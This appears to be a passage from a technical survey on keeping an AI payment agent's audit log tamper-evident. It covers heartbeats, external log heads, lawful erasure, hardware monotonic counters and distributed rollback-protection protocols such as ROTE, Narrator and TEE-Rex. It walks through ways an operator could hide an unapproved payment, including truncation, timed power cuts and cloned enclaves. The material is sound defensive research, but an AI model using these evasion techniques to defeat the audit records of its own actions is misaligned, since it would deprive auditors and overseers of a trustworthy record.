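Heartbeats are entries that the machine writes at fixed times even if nothing has happened, so a missing one is evidence of a problem. journald's empty seals serve the same purpose. Ma and Tsudik object that a fixed rate suits event-driven logs poorly because events come in bursts. One heartbeat per minute adds 44,640 entries in March, 37 times as many as the payment agent wrote, but at 300 bytes each they take up only about 13 megabytes. A bigger problem is that an operator with the current signing key can truncate the log and then write the missing heartbeats itself. Heartbeats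 help only if the writer has erased the keys for past periods, or if each one goes to an outside party as it is written.

### How many entries can disappear between heads

Sending heads outside at regular intervals combines the two ideas, because an overdue head is itself a warning. Let r be the number of entries per hour, T the hours between heads, and g the hours the outside party waits before treating a late head as an incident. The operator can remove at most r × (T + g) entries without contradicting a head or causing an alarm. The table sets g to zero and assumes that the payment agent writes 1,200 entries a month and a busy agent writes one every two seconds.

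| Time between heads | Payment agent | One busy agent | 200 busy agents sharing a log | Cost of 30 days of heads on a public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.03 | 30 | 6,000 | $99 |
| 15 minutes | 0.4 | 450 | 90,000 | $6.62 |
| 1 hour | 1.6 | 1,800 | 360,000 | $1.66 |
| 24 hours | 39 | 43,200 | 8,640,000 | $0.07 |

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the cost of recording events on a low-cost blockchain. Their recorder groups events in batches of 100, summarises each batch in a 32-byte hash with a Merkle tree (a structure that allows short proofs about single entries) and writes the hash to the blockchain. On a test network, recording 100,000 events cost $2.30, or 0.23 cents per hash. The price of a hash does not depend on how many events it covers, so agents that share a log also share the cost. Recording added a median of about 48 microseconds per event.

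The figures for the payment agent are averages, but an operator needs to remove only one entry. Whether it can hide a harmful action depends on whether a head leaves the machine between the action and the decision to hide it. An operator that decides in April to hide the payment can change only the entries after the last head. An operator that plans the payment in advance can, at any time in the month, make it just after a head goes out and replace the entry before the next one. An entry written at a random moment stays open to change for T/2 on average.

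Sending a head after every N entries limits the loss to N − 1 entries but doesn't limit how long entries can wait before a head covers them. With N = 100, the payment agent would send a head about every two and a half days. If it had written 1,199 entries in March instead of 1,200, the last head would cover entries up to 1,100, and the operator could remove the 99 entries after that, including the unapproved payment. A system can avoid this by sending a head after N entries or T hours, whichever comes first.

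Schneier and Kelsey recommend setting how often a machine reports by how often one expects break-ins, so a machine that might be broken into every minute should report once or twice a minute. This advice depends on the intruder arriving at an unpredictable time. If the operator is the suspect, the interval has to be shorter than the time the operator needs to notice a harmful action and rewrite the log, which for automated software may be less than a second.

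### Deleting old entries lawfully

The law requires some deletions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and in many cases lets a person demand its erasure. Both rules can apply to customers' messages in an agent's log. The AI Act's six-month rule sets a minimum retention period for logs, so it does not remove the duty to delete them eventually.

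An ordinary chain verifier treats even a lawful deletion as tampering. If the operator deletes entries 1 to 500, the verifier cannot compute h₅₀₁, because it lacks h₅₀₀. If a customer has entry 640 erased, the chain breaks there.

An operator can delete old entries by pruning the log. To remove the first 500, the operator signs a checkpoint containing the number 500, the hash h₅₀₀ and the date, and then deletes the entries. The verifier starts from h₅₀₀ and checks the remaining entries as usual. The signature alone proves very little, since an operator could invent a value for h₅₀₀ and build a new log on top of it. The checkpoint must therefore match a head that another party received while the deleted entries still existed.

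An auditor who holds only an older head, for entry 300, cannot connect it to h₅₀₀ once the entries between them are gone. The operator can prevent this by building the chain from a hash of each entry instead of the entry itself, and keeping the 200 hashes for entries 301 to 500, which take up 6,400 bytes. The auditor then recomputes the chain from those hashes.

Pruning can also make a correct query give a wrong answer. If entry 495 approves a payment in entry 510, a program that starts at entry 501 will count the payment as unapproved. Before deleting anything, the operator could run the audit program over the old entries in an enclave and keep an attested summary that gives the number of unapproved payments so far and lists the unused approvals.

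Databases record changes in a log so that they can rebuild their tables after a crash, and they routinely discard the old part of the log once they have saved the tables. *EnclaveDB* (Priebe, Vaswani and Costa, 2018) describes a database that runs in an enclave and whose security does not depend on trusting its administrator. Its protocol checks that the log is intact and current while several threads add entries and other entries are truncated. The whole system had an overhead of up to 40% on TPC-C, a standard test that simulates order processing.

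An enclave that prunes its log must be able to distinguish its own deletions from the operator's. It can do so with two counters that the operator cannot lower, one for the oldest entry that must survive and one for the newest. The enclave saves the checkpoint, raises the counter for the oldest entry and only then deletes the old entries. After a restart, it rejects a log that begins after the oldest required entry or ends before the newest. If a crash interrupts the deletion, the enclave can ignore any old entries that remain. If it deleted the entries first, a crash before it raised the counter would make a legitimate deletion look like an attack.

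### Erasing content while keeping the chain

An erasure request often concerns one person's data in the middle of a recent log, where pruning cannot help. The log writer can prepare for this by splitting each entry into a short record, which stays, and a payload, which may have to be deleted. The chain covers the records, and each record contains a hash of its payload.

aiAuthZ follows this pattern. When an entry passes its retention period, the gateway clears the encrypted payload, marks the row as redacted and keeps the row itself. It then adds an entry about the redaction to the chain. The row's hash covers the payload's hash and the decision, and not the encrypted data, so the chain still verifies. An auditor can see that the gateway allowed or denied a call at a certain point, but can no longer read what the call contained.

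Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, a term that usually means destroying the key so that the encrypted data becomes unreadable. The difference matters for backups because aiAuthZ encrypts its sensitive columns under one master key, which can still decrypt the payload in an old backup of the database. If each payload had its own random key, destroying that key would make every copy unreadable.

For erasure to work, the keys must not be derived from a secret that survives. Agent Flight Recorder derives each event's key from a master secret so that the operator can show an auditor selected events without revealing the others. Anyone with the master secret can recompute a deleted key, so this scheme is unsuitable for erasure. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme has the same limitation because it derives all its keys from A₀. Even independent keys return if the operator restores a backup of the key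 store, so a rollback can bring back data that the operator told a customer it had erased.

The hash left after a payload is deleted can also leak its content. For example, a modern graphics card can hash all ten billion ten-digit telephone numbers in less than a minute and find the one that matches. The writer should therefore hash the payload together with a long random value, store that value with the payload, and delete both when the payload has to be removed.

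### Telling a lawful deletion from an attack

The position of a gap is the easiest clue to whether entries were deleted lawfully. Retention rules remove the oldest entries first, and erasure empties payloads but leaves their records in place, so neither explains a log that ends before the last chain head an outside party received.

If the beginning of the log is missing, the verifier has to check whether the deleted entries were old enough to delete. The dates in the log come from the operator, which could have pruned last week's entries and claimed they were a year old. Heads held outside the operator's control let the verifier check the entries' minimum age without relying on the operator's clock. If an auditor received the head for entry 500 on 1 March, entries 1 to 500 existed by then, and after 1 September they are all at least six months old. If the operator prunes them in April, or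 prunes beyond entry 500 without a receipt for a later head, the verifier should report a deletion it cannot justify.

When an entry's payload is empty, the verifier looks for a later entry in the chain that names the redacted entry and gives the date and reason. If there is none, the operator may have withheld the content. If the reason is the retention period, the verifier can check the receipt dates to see whether it had run out. If the reason is a customer's request, the verifier cannot tell from the log whether the request was genuine, because the operator could have written it.

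Suppose the operator submits a log for the April audit in which the payload of entry 1,150 has been cleared and a redaction entry cites a request from the supplier. If the record outside the payload shows that the entry is a payment with no approval number, the query still returns 1. If those fields were in the payload, the program can return only "undecidable", and the auditor would have to ask the supplier whether it had made the request.

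## Monotonic counters on a single machine

An enclave that starts with empty memory can detect an old log only by checking it against state that the operator cannot roll back. One option on the same machine is a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that software can raise but not lower. Restoring the disk from a backup does not change the counter.

### The counter-and-seal scheme

Suppose the program that writes the payment agent's log runs in an enclave of its own, the logging enclave. It keeps the log head in memory and also seals it to disk, so that it can resume after a restart. For each new entry n it takes three steps:

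1. It adds the entry to the log and computes the new head.
2. It raises the counter from n − 1 to n.
3. It seals the head together with the number n and writes the sealed file to disk.

After a restart, the operator supplies a sealed file containing a number x. The logging enclave reads the counter's value, c, and continues only if x = c.

At the end of March the counter stands at 1,200. The backup made after entry 1,100 contains the number 1,100, so the enclave rejects it. If the operator supplies the newest sealed file with a log cut after entry 1,149, the numbers agree but the log does not match the sealed head. Comparing the sealed number with the counter would also stop the attack on the privacy budget in *MammothDP*.

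A counter can only detect a rollback, as the analysis in *Chimera* points out, so the latest log still has to survive somewhere.

### A crash between the two steps

No enclave can raise a counter and write a file to disk in one indivisible step, so the machine can always fail between the two. Suppose the counter stands at 1,149 and the agent is about to log the unapproved payment as entry 1,150. The logging enclave raises the counter to 1,150, and the power fails before the sealed file reaches the disk. The newest file is still number 1,149. The enclave will not resume from a file numbered below the counter, so it can never create file 1,150.

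An operator that deletes file 1,150 and supplies file 1,149 leaves the same evidence as an accident, so the enclave cannot determine whether an attack occurred.

Accepting a file that is one step behind the counter would avoid the lockout, but it would also let the operator drop the latest entry at any time. A program that limits PIN guesses could not enforce any limit, because the attacker could restore the previous file after every guess.

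The logging enclave can instead write the sealed file first and raise the counter second. An accidental crash in between does no harm, because the counter still stands at 1,149 and file 1,149 is still on disk. But the operator can also cause that crash on purpose. It submits a harmless database lookup as entry 1,150, waits for the sealed file and cuts the power before the counter moves. Then it restarts the enclave from file 1,149, submits the unapproved payment and lets the enclave raise the counter. Two genuine files now have the number 1,150. Once the payment has gone out, the operator restarts the enclave from the file with the lookup, and the log continues without the payment.

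### How Memoir, Ariadne and Palaemon deal with crashes

Memoir, the system by Parno and colleagues that recovers by re-execution, stores a summary of the program's whole history in protected memory, where the basic scheme stores a count. Call this summary s. Each sealed file contains the summary t that was current when the program made it. The host computer saves each request q to disk before passing it to the program along with the latest sealed file. The program then has three possible responses:

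- If t = s, the file is current. The program sets s to H(t ‖ q), carries out the request and returns the result with a new sealed file.
- If s = H(t ‖ q), the program accepted this same request before a crash. It carries out the request again and gets the same result.
- In any other case, it refuses.

After a crash during entry 1,150, only the payment request matches the stored summary, so the operator cannot substitute the lookup for it. An honest operator still has the payment request on disk and can always continue. The program must be deterministic, so its random numbers must come from a seed in the sealed state, and the time must be included in the request.

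Parno and colleagues rejected a simpler design in which the program returns an encrypted result and updates its protected memory only when the host confirms that it has saved the result. The host could learn something from the size of the encrypted result or how long the program took to produce it, and then decline to confirm. Someone guessing PINs might recognise a wrong guess this way and undo it by preventing the memory update.

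Memoir's basic version writes to protected memory once per request. On the chips of the time, that memory tolerated about 100,000 writes, so one request a second would wear it out in less than 28 hours. An optimised version writes only twice per boot, but needs an uninterruptible power supply because a sudden power failure would erase its summary of past requests.

*Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) is designed to minimise this wear. It guarantees that an attacker cannot pass off an old state as current, that a program which has accepted an input either continues with that input or stops, and that a power failure never permanently locks the program out. Ariadne writes the sealed state first and then updates the protected memory. Each update changes a single bit of that memory, the theoretical minimum. A Gray code makes this possible by ordering the bit patterns so that neighbours differ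 in one bit. Going from 7 to 8 changes one bit in a Gray code (0100 to 1100) but four in ordinary binary (0111 to 1000).

Palaemon, which Gregor, Ozga and colleagues (2020) describe in *Trust Management as a Service*, takes a different approach and treats every crash as an attack. It is a service that stores keys for other programs and the expected hashes of their files. It compares a hardware counter c with a version number v in its own encrypted database:

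1. At startup, Palaemon exits unless v = c.
2. It raises c by one, checks that c is now exactly v + 1, and only then accepts requests.
3. While it runs, v stays one behind c, however many updates it handles.
4. When it shuts down properly, it saves the database and raises v, so that the two agree again.

Any copy of the database made during a run contains a version that is too low, so Palaemon will not start from it. For the same reason, Palaemon will not start from its database after a genuine crash. Gregor and colleagues accept this because well-maintained servers rarely fail without warning, and a failure would require switching to another instance anyway. In return, Palaemon increments the hardware counter only once per run and reaches throughput five orders of magnitude higher than SGX's own counters.

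A logging enclave that followed Palaemon's rule would never continue a log after a crash. The operator could still end the March log early by unplugging the machine, but the sealed version would show that the log had not closed properly.

### Speed and wear

Intel's SGX once came with a counter service, which Matetic and colleagues measured in 2017. Incrementing a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the computer model, and reading one took 60 to 140 milliseconds. The memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. Reinstalling Intel's platform software or removing the motherboard battery deleted all counters. They also worried about the security of storing the counters outside the processor, in a passive flash chip that also holds the computer's startup firmware.

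The enclave should refuse to start if its counter has been deleted. If the program takes a missing counter to mean a first run, the operator can delete the counter and begin a new log at entry 1. The auditor therefore needs to know which counter belongs to which log.

*CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) compares the SGX service with two other kinds of hardware. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a separate security chip found in most PCs and servers. eMMC, flash storage common in phones and small devices, can include a replay-protected memory block (RPMB). The block accepts a write only if the command has a valid MAC that covers the block's current counter value, so nobody can reuse an old command. The last column shows how many days each limit would last if an agent logged one entry a second and raised the counter each time (the limit divided by 86,400).

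| Counter | Time to raise | Time to read | Limit on increments | Lifetime at one entry a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX service | 80–250 ms | 60–140 ms | 1.05 million | 12 days |
| TPM | about 25 ms | about 15 ms | 0.3–1.4 million | 3.5–16 days |
| eMMC with RPMB | 20 ms | 3.8 ms | 4.3 billion | 136 years |

TPMs vary widely in speed. *Chimera* reports that incrementing a TPM counter takes about 97 milliseconds and reading one takes 35. The specification that Parno and colleagues worked from required TPMs to support only one increment every five seconds, which is too slow for this agent even if wear were not a concern. The payment agent, with 1,200 entries a month, could have used even the SGX service for about 73 years.

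Replay-protected flash lasts long enough, but somebody has to install its secret key, and anyone who knows the key can write to the block. Hartono and colleagues assume that this installation is trustworthy, but in an audit the operator should not install the key. Hartono and colleagues also ran their performance tests on a simulated counter with the delays in the table, not on a real chip.

The usual remedy for slow counters is to raise them once for a group of updates. This helps when 200 busy agents share a log and write 100 entries a second, which is twice what the fastest counter in the table can handle. CRISP acknowledges each disk write immediately, queues the writes and raises the counter once per batch. In a single-threaded disk test, a batch covered 206 disk synchronisations on average and took 63 milliseconds. In a standard order-processing test, a protected database ran at 83%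 of the speed of the unprotected version.

Batching leaves a short gap in which the operator can roll back acknowledged writes. Hartono and colleagues put it at up to 40 milliseconds for the replay-protected flash, or about four entries in the shared log. To close the gap, a program can call a function that waits until the counter covers its latest write, and only then let anything leave the machine. An operator could try to lengthen the gap by slowing the counter, so CRISP stops the program if a write waits too long. Under CRISP, a program that crashes after saving a new version number but before raising the counter still cannot restart without a fresh environment.

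### What current platforms offer

Most enclaves in use today have no such counter. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces*, a support page last reviewed in August 2021, states that Intel removed the SGX counter service from all Linux systems with version 2.9 of its development kit. A companion page from Intel adds that server hardware lacks the component that provided the service. The service remained available only on Windows 10 PCs. In release notes of 4 March 2026, Intel (2026) expects to stop service updates for the Windows versions of the development kit and platform software by the end of 2026. The Linux versions continue but do not include counters.

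Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP never had an equivalent to SGX's monotonic counters. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) state in *CVM-Store* that the virtual machines they protect have no local hardware feature for checking freshness. An earlier attempt to add SGX counters to such machines took 60 to 250 milliseconds per update and wore the counters out within days. Sommer and colleagues therefore keep the counter in a trusted service elsewhere. TDX does include a trusted timer, according to *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), while SGX lost its trusted time function in 2020. An enclave can use a timer to check the date, but not to find out how many entries a log had at an earlier date.

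Amazon's Nitro Enclaves have no persistent storage. Each enclave's security module supplies attestation documents, measurement registers and random numbers, but no counter that survives a restart.

Some cloud providers use a TPM for counters, according to Intel's support page. The enclave has to reach the TPM through the host's software, so the operator could return an old reply or forward the request to a TPM in another machine. The enclave can prevent this by putting a nonce in each request and accepting only replies that include the nonce and are signed by the TPM chosen when the log began. In a virtual machine, the TPM is often a program, and its counter is only as reliable as the party that stores the program's state.

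The missing counters are a design choice. Keyfort, the RISC-V enclave system described in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, builds counters into the small trusted program that manages its enclaves, where each one takes up 24 bytes. Including a counter's value when sealing a 16-byte state adds between 0.88% and 1.63% to the delay. For a one-megabyte state, it adds less than 0.01%.

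A counter on one machine also causes trouble when the program moves to another. Without a way to transfer the value, the new machine's counter starts at zero, and the program cannot use it to recognise old files from the previous machine. TALOS, the system in *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025), transfers the old value as an offset and adds it to the new counter's value. A log that moves after entry 1,200 would have the value 1,203 after three more entries. The old machine must stop writing when the log moves, or two logs will continue from entry 1,200.

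### Cloned enclaves

Two logs can also continue from the same entry on a single machine. Every copy of a program on one SGX chip gets the same sealing key, so it can open the same sealed files. The hardware prevents the operator from copying a running enclave's memory, but the operator can still start a second enclave from the same file. Briongos and colleagues report that Intel acknowledges it has no mechanism to tell such copies apart.

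Suppose the operator starts two copies of the logging enclave, A and B, from sealed file 1,149. The file matches the counter, so both copies pass the startup check. A then logs the unapproved payment and raises the counter to 1,150. If B checks the counter only when it starts, it continues to report 1,149 entries and no unapproved payment. The startup check doesn't prevent this because the file was current when both copies loaded it.

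Briongos and colleagues took 72 SGX applications from two public lists and assessed them mainly by reading their papers and documentation, so their results show weak designs rather than actual break-ins. They counted an attack only if it exploited the enclave's state in a meaningful way, so merely stopping the enclave did not count. They found 14 applications open to cloning. Three of these used monotonic counters against rollback. The other 11 had no protection against either attack, although seven of them seal no state and so cannot be rolled back.

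The 14 applications fall into three groups. Five keep a database in memory, and an attacker can show users different data by connecting them to different copies. Seven save sealed state, and an attacker can produce several valid versions of it. The last two are privacy proxies that mix many users' requests, and an attacker who gives each user a separate copy can see who requested what. Nine of the 14 databases were vulnerable, the highest rate of any type of application.

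BI-SGX, a service for computing on private data, shows how a counter can fail. It stores sealed records, and researchers ask it to run a function on the record with a given number. Earlier researchers found that the number was not part of the sealed data, so the server could return any record it liked. They proposed sealing each record with a number taken from a monotonic counter. Briongos and colleagues describe how two copies defeat this fix:

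1. The counter stands at 10. The operator gives record d to copy E and record d′ to copy E′.
2. E raises the counter to 11, and the operator pauses it before it reads the result.
3. E′ raises the counter to 12.
4. The operator lets both continue. Both read 12, and each seals its own record as number 12.
5. When a researcher asks for record 12, the server can return either.

The attack depends on incrementing and reading the counter in separate steps. If the hardware returned the new value as part of the increment, E would get 11 and E′ would get 12. A program can also reject any value other than its own last number plus one. E′ would then read 12 instead of 11 and stop. Palaemon makes this check at startup, so a second instance exits immediately.

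An audit enclave that only reads a log never increments the counter, so this check does not help it. It has to compare the log with the counter again for every query, after the auditor's nonce arrives. Even at SGX's old counter-read speeds, that would have added less than a fifth of a second per query.

CloneBuster, an earlier system by Briongos and colleagues, detects copies of an enclave without using a counter. Each enclave fills a particular part of the processor's cache and measures whether something keeps evicting its data, which would indicate a copy doing the same. With a demanding program running alongside, CloneBuster had an F1 score as high as 0.99, where F1 combines missed copies and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. Proof of Luck, one of the 72 applications, instead reserves every counter on the machine when it starts, which prevents copies from starting but also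 blocks any other program that needs a counter.

### Which log a counter protects

A counter protects the state of the program that increments it. In the basic scheme, that program is the logging enclave. The audit enclave is a different program with a different measurement, so it must either read the same counter or ask the logging enclave for a signed log head that includes the auditor's nonce.

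Ordinary software writes many agents' logs. A counter in the audit enclave does not protect such a log, because it tracks only the enclave's own state. A log head that the enclave sealed during a run on 27 March would help only as much as the auditor's own note from that day, because it covers no later entries.

The ordinary logging software could raise a TPM counter for each entry. After 1,200 entries the counter would stand at 1,200, so the operator could not present the first 1,149 as the whole log. But if the operator rewrote the log from entry 1,150 onwards, replacing a payment at that entry with a harmless lookup, the number of entries would still match the counter, which stores nothing about their contents. Only a logging program that the operator cannot alter, and whose signing key the operator cannot use, can tie each number to one particular entry.

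## Counters kept by a group of enclaves: ROTE and later protocols

Enclaves on several machines can do without counter hardware by keeping one another's counters in protected memory, so that an enclave that restarts can fetch its counter from the others. ROTE, a system by Matetic and colleagues, works this way. Each machine runs a service called the rollback enclave, which keeps counters for all the protected programs on that machine. The rollback enclave also has its own counter, the only one it registers with the other rollback enclaves in its group.

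### How ROTE saves a number

Suppose the payment agent's logging enclave is the only program using the service on its machine, and both counters stand at 1,149. To write entry 1,150:

1. The logging enclave requests the next number from the rollback enclave on its machine.
2. The rollback enclave raises the logging enclave's counter and its own to 1,150, in memory only.
3. It signs its own new value and sends it to every member of the group.
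4. Each member writes the value into a table in its memory and returns an echo of the message.
5. Once enough echoes have arrived, the rollback enclave sends each one back to the member it came from.
6. Each member compares the returned echo with its table and, if the two agree, sends a final acknowledgement.
7. Once enough acknowledgements have arrived, the rollback enclave seals its state with the value 1,150, stores it on disk and returns the number to the logging enclave.
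8. The logging enclave seals its log head with the number 1,150.

Without steps 5 and 6, a member that restarts during an update could undo it. Keshavarzi and colleagues give an example with three members, here called B, C and D, in which two confirmations complete an update. D stores 1,150 and confirms. D then crashes, loses its memory and rebuilds its table from B and C, which have not yet received the message, so D returns to 1,149. C then receives 1,150 and confirms. The writer has its two confirmations, but only C holds the new number, and a later reader who reaches B and D will accept the old one. In ROTE, D would compare the returned echo for 1,150 with the 1,149 in its table and send no acknowledgement.

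The members that answered the first round may be unreachable in the second, so Keshavarzi and colleagues classify ROTE as safe but not certain to finish an update.

### Reading the number and recovering after a restart

When the logging enclave starts, the operating system gives it a sealed file. The enclave unseals the file, reads the number in it and requests its counter from the rollback enclave. The rollback enclave might itself be an old copy, so it first fetches its own value from the group. The logging enclave continues only if the counter it receives equals the number in the file.

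A restarted rollback enclave has more to rebuild:

1. It agrees new session keys with the members, because it has lost the old ones.
2. It loads its sealed state from disk and reads the counter value inside.
3. It requests the group's records. Each member returns the latest signed value it holds for this machine, along with the values for all the other machines.
4. It takes the highest value for its own machine and compares it with the one from disk. If they match, it refills its table and resumes.

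If the operator supplies the state saved at entry 1,100, the members return 1,150 and the rollback enclave refuses to continue. The same thing can happen to an honest operator after a power failure, because ROTE, like the basic hardware scheme, raises the counter before it seals the file.

### How many members a group needs

Matetic and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the operating system on every machine and the whole network, who can restart any enclave at will, and who has also broken the hardware protection of some processors. Let f be the number of members with broken protection, which may therefore return false answers. Let u be the number of members that do not respond during an update or a read, for whatever reason. The group size n follows from four steps:

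1. An update has to finish with u members silent, so it can wait for at most q = n − u confirmations. A read can likewise wait for at most q answers.
2. Any two sets of q members out of n have at least 2q − n members in common.
3. Up to f of the common members may hide the new number and return an old one. At least one honest member must remain, so 2q − n ≥ f + 1.
4. Putting n − u in place of q gives n − 2u ≥ f + 1, so the smallest group has n = f + 2u + 1 members, and the quorum is q = f + u + 1.

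The reader needs only one honest answer because the writer signs every counter value. A faulty member can withhold the latest value but cannot forge a higher one, so the reader can safely take the highest value with a valid signature.

With f = 1 and u = 1, the group has four members and each operation needs three of them. Suppose A misses the update to 1,150, while B, C and D confirm it. After a restart, D is unreachable. A returns 1,149 because it missed the update, and B, whose hardware the attacker has broken, falsely returns 1,149. C returns 1,150, so the reader rejects the old file. If the group had only A, B and D, with a quorum of two, the answers from A and B would be enough for the reader to accept the old file.

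| Broken members (f) | Silent members (u) | Group size (n) | Quorum (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

### The guarantee and the speed

Matetic and colleagues state that an attacker can violate integrity only by resetting all participating platforms to their initial state. Resetting only a few doesn't help the attacker, because the rest still hold the counter values. A full reset erases the counters of every program in the group, so the attacker cannot return the log to a chosen entry, such as entry 1,100.

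Niu, Peng and colleagues (2022) found in *Narrator* that an attacker could use ROTE's restart procedure to create two groups running in parallel, and so roll programs back or fork them. In their repaired version, a member that receives a request for new session keys first contacts the others and waits for enough replies to confirm that it still belongs to the live group. Gregor and colleagues also rate ROTE's protection as less robust than a hardware counter's, because ROTE keeps its counters only in memory.

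A group of enclaves on a local network updated a counter in 1 to 2 milliseconds, compared with 80 to 250 milliseconds for Intel's old counter service. The group also keeps its counters in memory, which does not wear out. When the enclaves were in different parts of the world, updates took hundreds of milliseconds or more.

Niu and colleagues measured 4.32 milliseconds per update for ROTE with five nodes and a 10-kilobyte state, or 231 sequential updates a second. The 200 busy agents that share a log write 100 entries a second, so even without batching they would use less than half that capacity.

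### Does ROTE need 3f + 1 members?

Decentralized Thoughts, a blog on distributed computing, argues that ROTE needs 3f + 1 members to be both safe and live, where "live" means that operations eventually finish. Malicious members can also stop responding. For operations to finish even when all f of them do, u must be at least f, and setting u = f in the formula f + 2u + 1 gives 3f + 1.

The blog supports this with a proof that enclaves without protected storage do no better than ordinary servers against an attacker who can restart them. In the proof, three parties, A, B and C, must agree on a value while the network between A and C is slow. B's enclave always runs the correct program, but the attacker controls B's machine. The attacker starts the enclave with input 1 and lets it talk only to A, so A settles on 1. The attacker then restarts the enclave with input 0 and lets it talk only to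 C, so C settles on 0.

In ROTE, the restarted B would have to recover before it answered anyone. With three members and a quorum of two, B needs replies from both A and C to recover, but it can reach only C. B therefore never answers, C never reaches a decision, and the group stops without contradicting itself. The proof shows that the group can be forced to give either a wrong answer or none. ROTE is designed to give none, so the proof does not refute its safety.

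ROTE's formula also matches a general limit. According to *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (2025), a replicated service on a network with unpredictable delays can both stay consistent against attackers who control less than a share α of its members and keep working against attackers who control less than a share β if and only if α + 2β ≤ 1. Counted in members, this is f + 2u < n, which is the same as ROTE's n ≥ f + 2u + 1.

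The criticism is therefore right for a service that must survive sabotage. ROTE, however, assumes an attacker who controls the entire network and can silence every member whatever the value of u, so u covers only accidental failures and can be smaller than f. An auditor who treats a missing answer as a finding could accept five members with f = 2 and u = 1, where 3f + 1 would require seven.

### LCM: the clients keep the memory

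A service's clients can also keep records that reveal a rollback. In Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), by Brandenburger and colleagues, each client keeps a small, fixed-size record that includes the sequence number of its last operation and a hash of the history up to that point. The client sends this record with its next request, and the enclave compares it with its own history. If the operator has rolled the enclave back to before the client's last operation, the two will not match.

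The operator can still run two copies of the enclave and send different clients to each. LCM then guarantees *fork-linearizability*. Every client sees a history in which operations take effect one at a time and in a consistent order, and if two clients both see an operation, they saw the same history before it. After separating two clients, the operator must keep them apart forever, because the first operation from one side that reaches the other exposes the split. The two clients could also detect it by comparing their histories over a separate channel, such as the telephone. Brandenburger and colleagues describe this as the strongest consistency available when clients do not communicate with each other and the enclave has no protected persistent memory.

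LCM also reports when an operation is *stable*, meaning that other clients have seen its effects. An operation becomes stable with respect to a client once that client completes an operation with a higher sequence number. Operations that are stable among more than half of the clients form a single history that a fork cannot split. A key-value store running in an enclave with LCM reached 72% to 98% of the throughput of the same store in an enclave without LCM.

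For an agent's log, the clients could be the auditor, the accountants and an insurer. The model assumes that clients are honest and trust one another, so the operator's software does not qualify as a client. Like the auditor's note of 27 March, the clients' records cover only the entries that existed at their last query, so entry 1,150 is unprotected until a client queries again.

### Narrator: a group that stores hashes

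Narrator, by Niu and colleagues, is broadly similar to ROTE, but its members store a hash instead of a number. The program saves its current state and the incoming request to disk, registers a hash of both with the group, and only then carries out the request. As in Memoir, a deterministic program can therefore resume after a crash by repeating that one request. Unlike a number, a hash also fixes the contents of entry 1,150.

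A Narrator update takes two rounds. The local member sends the hash to all members and waits for f + 1 echoes, then announces the decision and waits for f + 1 confirmations. The group has 2f + 1 members, where f counts members that have crashed or not finished restarting. Niu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot break any enclave's hardware. In ROTE's formula, f counts broken members instead, and setting it to zero gives the same group size, written as 2u + 1. A single broken member could defeat Narrator if it were the only member that took part in both a write and a later read.

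With five nodes, Narrator handled 5,880 updates a second in batches of 60, and 1,730 in batches of 10. Response times were 3 to 8 milliseconds. The speed comes largely from batching and from sending the second round of one update along with the first round of the next. Without these techniques, Narrator handled 231 updates a second, the same as ROTE, and Niu and colleagues note that ROTE could use batches too. They ran the tests on four desktop computers, and the larger groups had more than one node on a machine. On a simulated wider network with a round trip of 20 milliseconds, an update took about 45 to 50 milliseconds.

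ROTE needs a trusted administrator to set up the group, because otherwise the operator could create two groups and keep a different history in each. In Narrator, each member instead registers its machine's identifier on a public blockchain when it first starts. A second member on the same machine would find the earlier entry and stop. Niu and colleagues designed this step but did not build or time it.

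### Designs that expect rollbacks: RR and TEE-Rex

Standard crash-tolerant protocols assume that a server comes back with its data intact, while standard Byzantine protocols, designed for malicious servers, assume that a faulty server may do anything. An enclave that restarts from an old file lies between the two, because it runs the correct program on outdated data. *RR: A Fault Model for Efficient TEE Replication* (Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues, 2023) defines a fault model for this case, with separate limits on how many members may be down at once and how many may have been rolled back at once. If too many are down, the service stops, and if too many have been rolled back, it may return old data.

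Dinis and colleagues give an example with seven members, of which two may be down and four rolled back. A write goes to five members, so one copy survives even if four of them lose it. A designer can adapt an existing crash-tolerant protocol by resizing the sets of members it reads from and writes to. Dinis and colleagues did this for two widely used protocols, one for shared storage and one for agreement, and built a metadata service on top of them.

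Keshavarzi and colleagues report an error in the shared-storage version. The protocol accepts a member's confirmation of a write without checking whether that member has since restarted, so the case of member D applies. The model also leaves out members that crash and never return.

Members running the TEE-Rex protocol keep the data only in memory, and a restarted member does not answer reads until it has rebuilt its data from the others. Each member has an *incarnation number*, which goes up at every restart, and a list of the highest incarnation numbers it has seen for the other members. In the example, D confirms the update as incarnation 1. After its crash it contacts C as incarnation 2, and C records the new number. When C later confirms the update, it sends its list with the confirmation. The list shows that D's confirmation came from an earlier incarnation, so the writer discards that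 confirmation and sends D the update again.

An incarnation number must never repeat, which would normally require a hardware counter. A restarting TEE-Rex member instead gets its last number from the group, adds one and stores the result with enough other members before using it.

TEE-Rex never returns old data, however many members the attacker rolls back. Keshavarzi and colleagues prove that d + c + 1 members are necessary and sufficient for progress, where d is the number that crash for good or never stop crashing, and c is the number that crash at least once. One permanent crash and no others requires three members, while one permanent crash and two restarts require five. If more members crash than this allows, the protocol still makes progress as long as the crashes are separated by at least 12 times the longest message delay. Reads and writes take four message delays when nothing fails,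 the same as in protocols that handle only crashes. The paper contains no speed measurements.

### Consensus protocols in 2026

Blockchains and replicated databases need more than a counter, because their members must agree on one order for all requests. Many newer agreement protocols put a small trusted part in an enclave so that a malicious member cannot vote twice. They can then tolerate f faulty members with 2f + 1 members in total, where ordinary protocols need 3f + 1. An attacker who restarts the enclave from an old state, or clones it, can vote twice again. According to *Chimera*, most systems that run such a service inside enclaves do not consider rollback.

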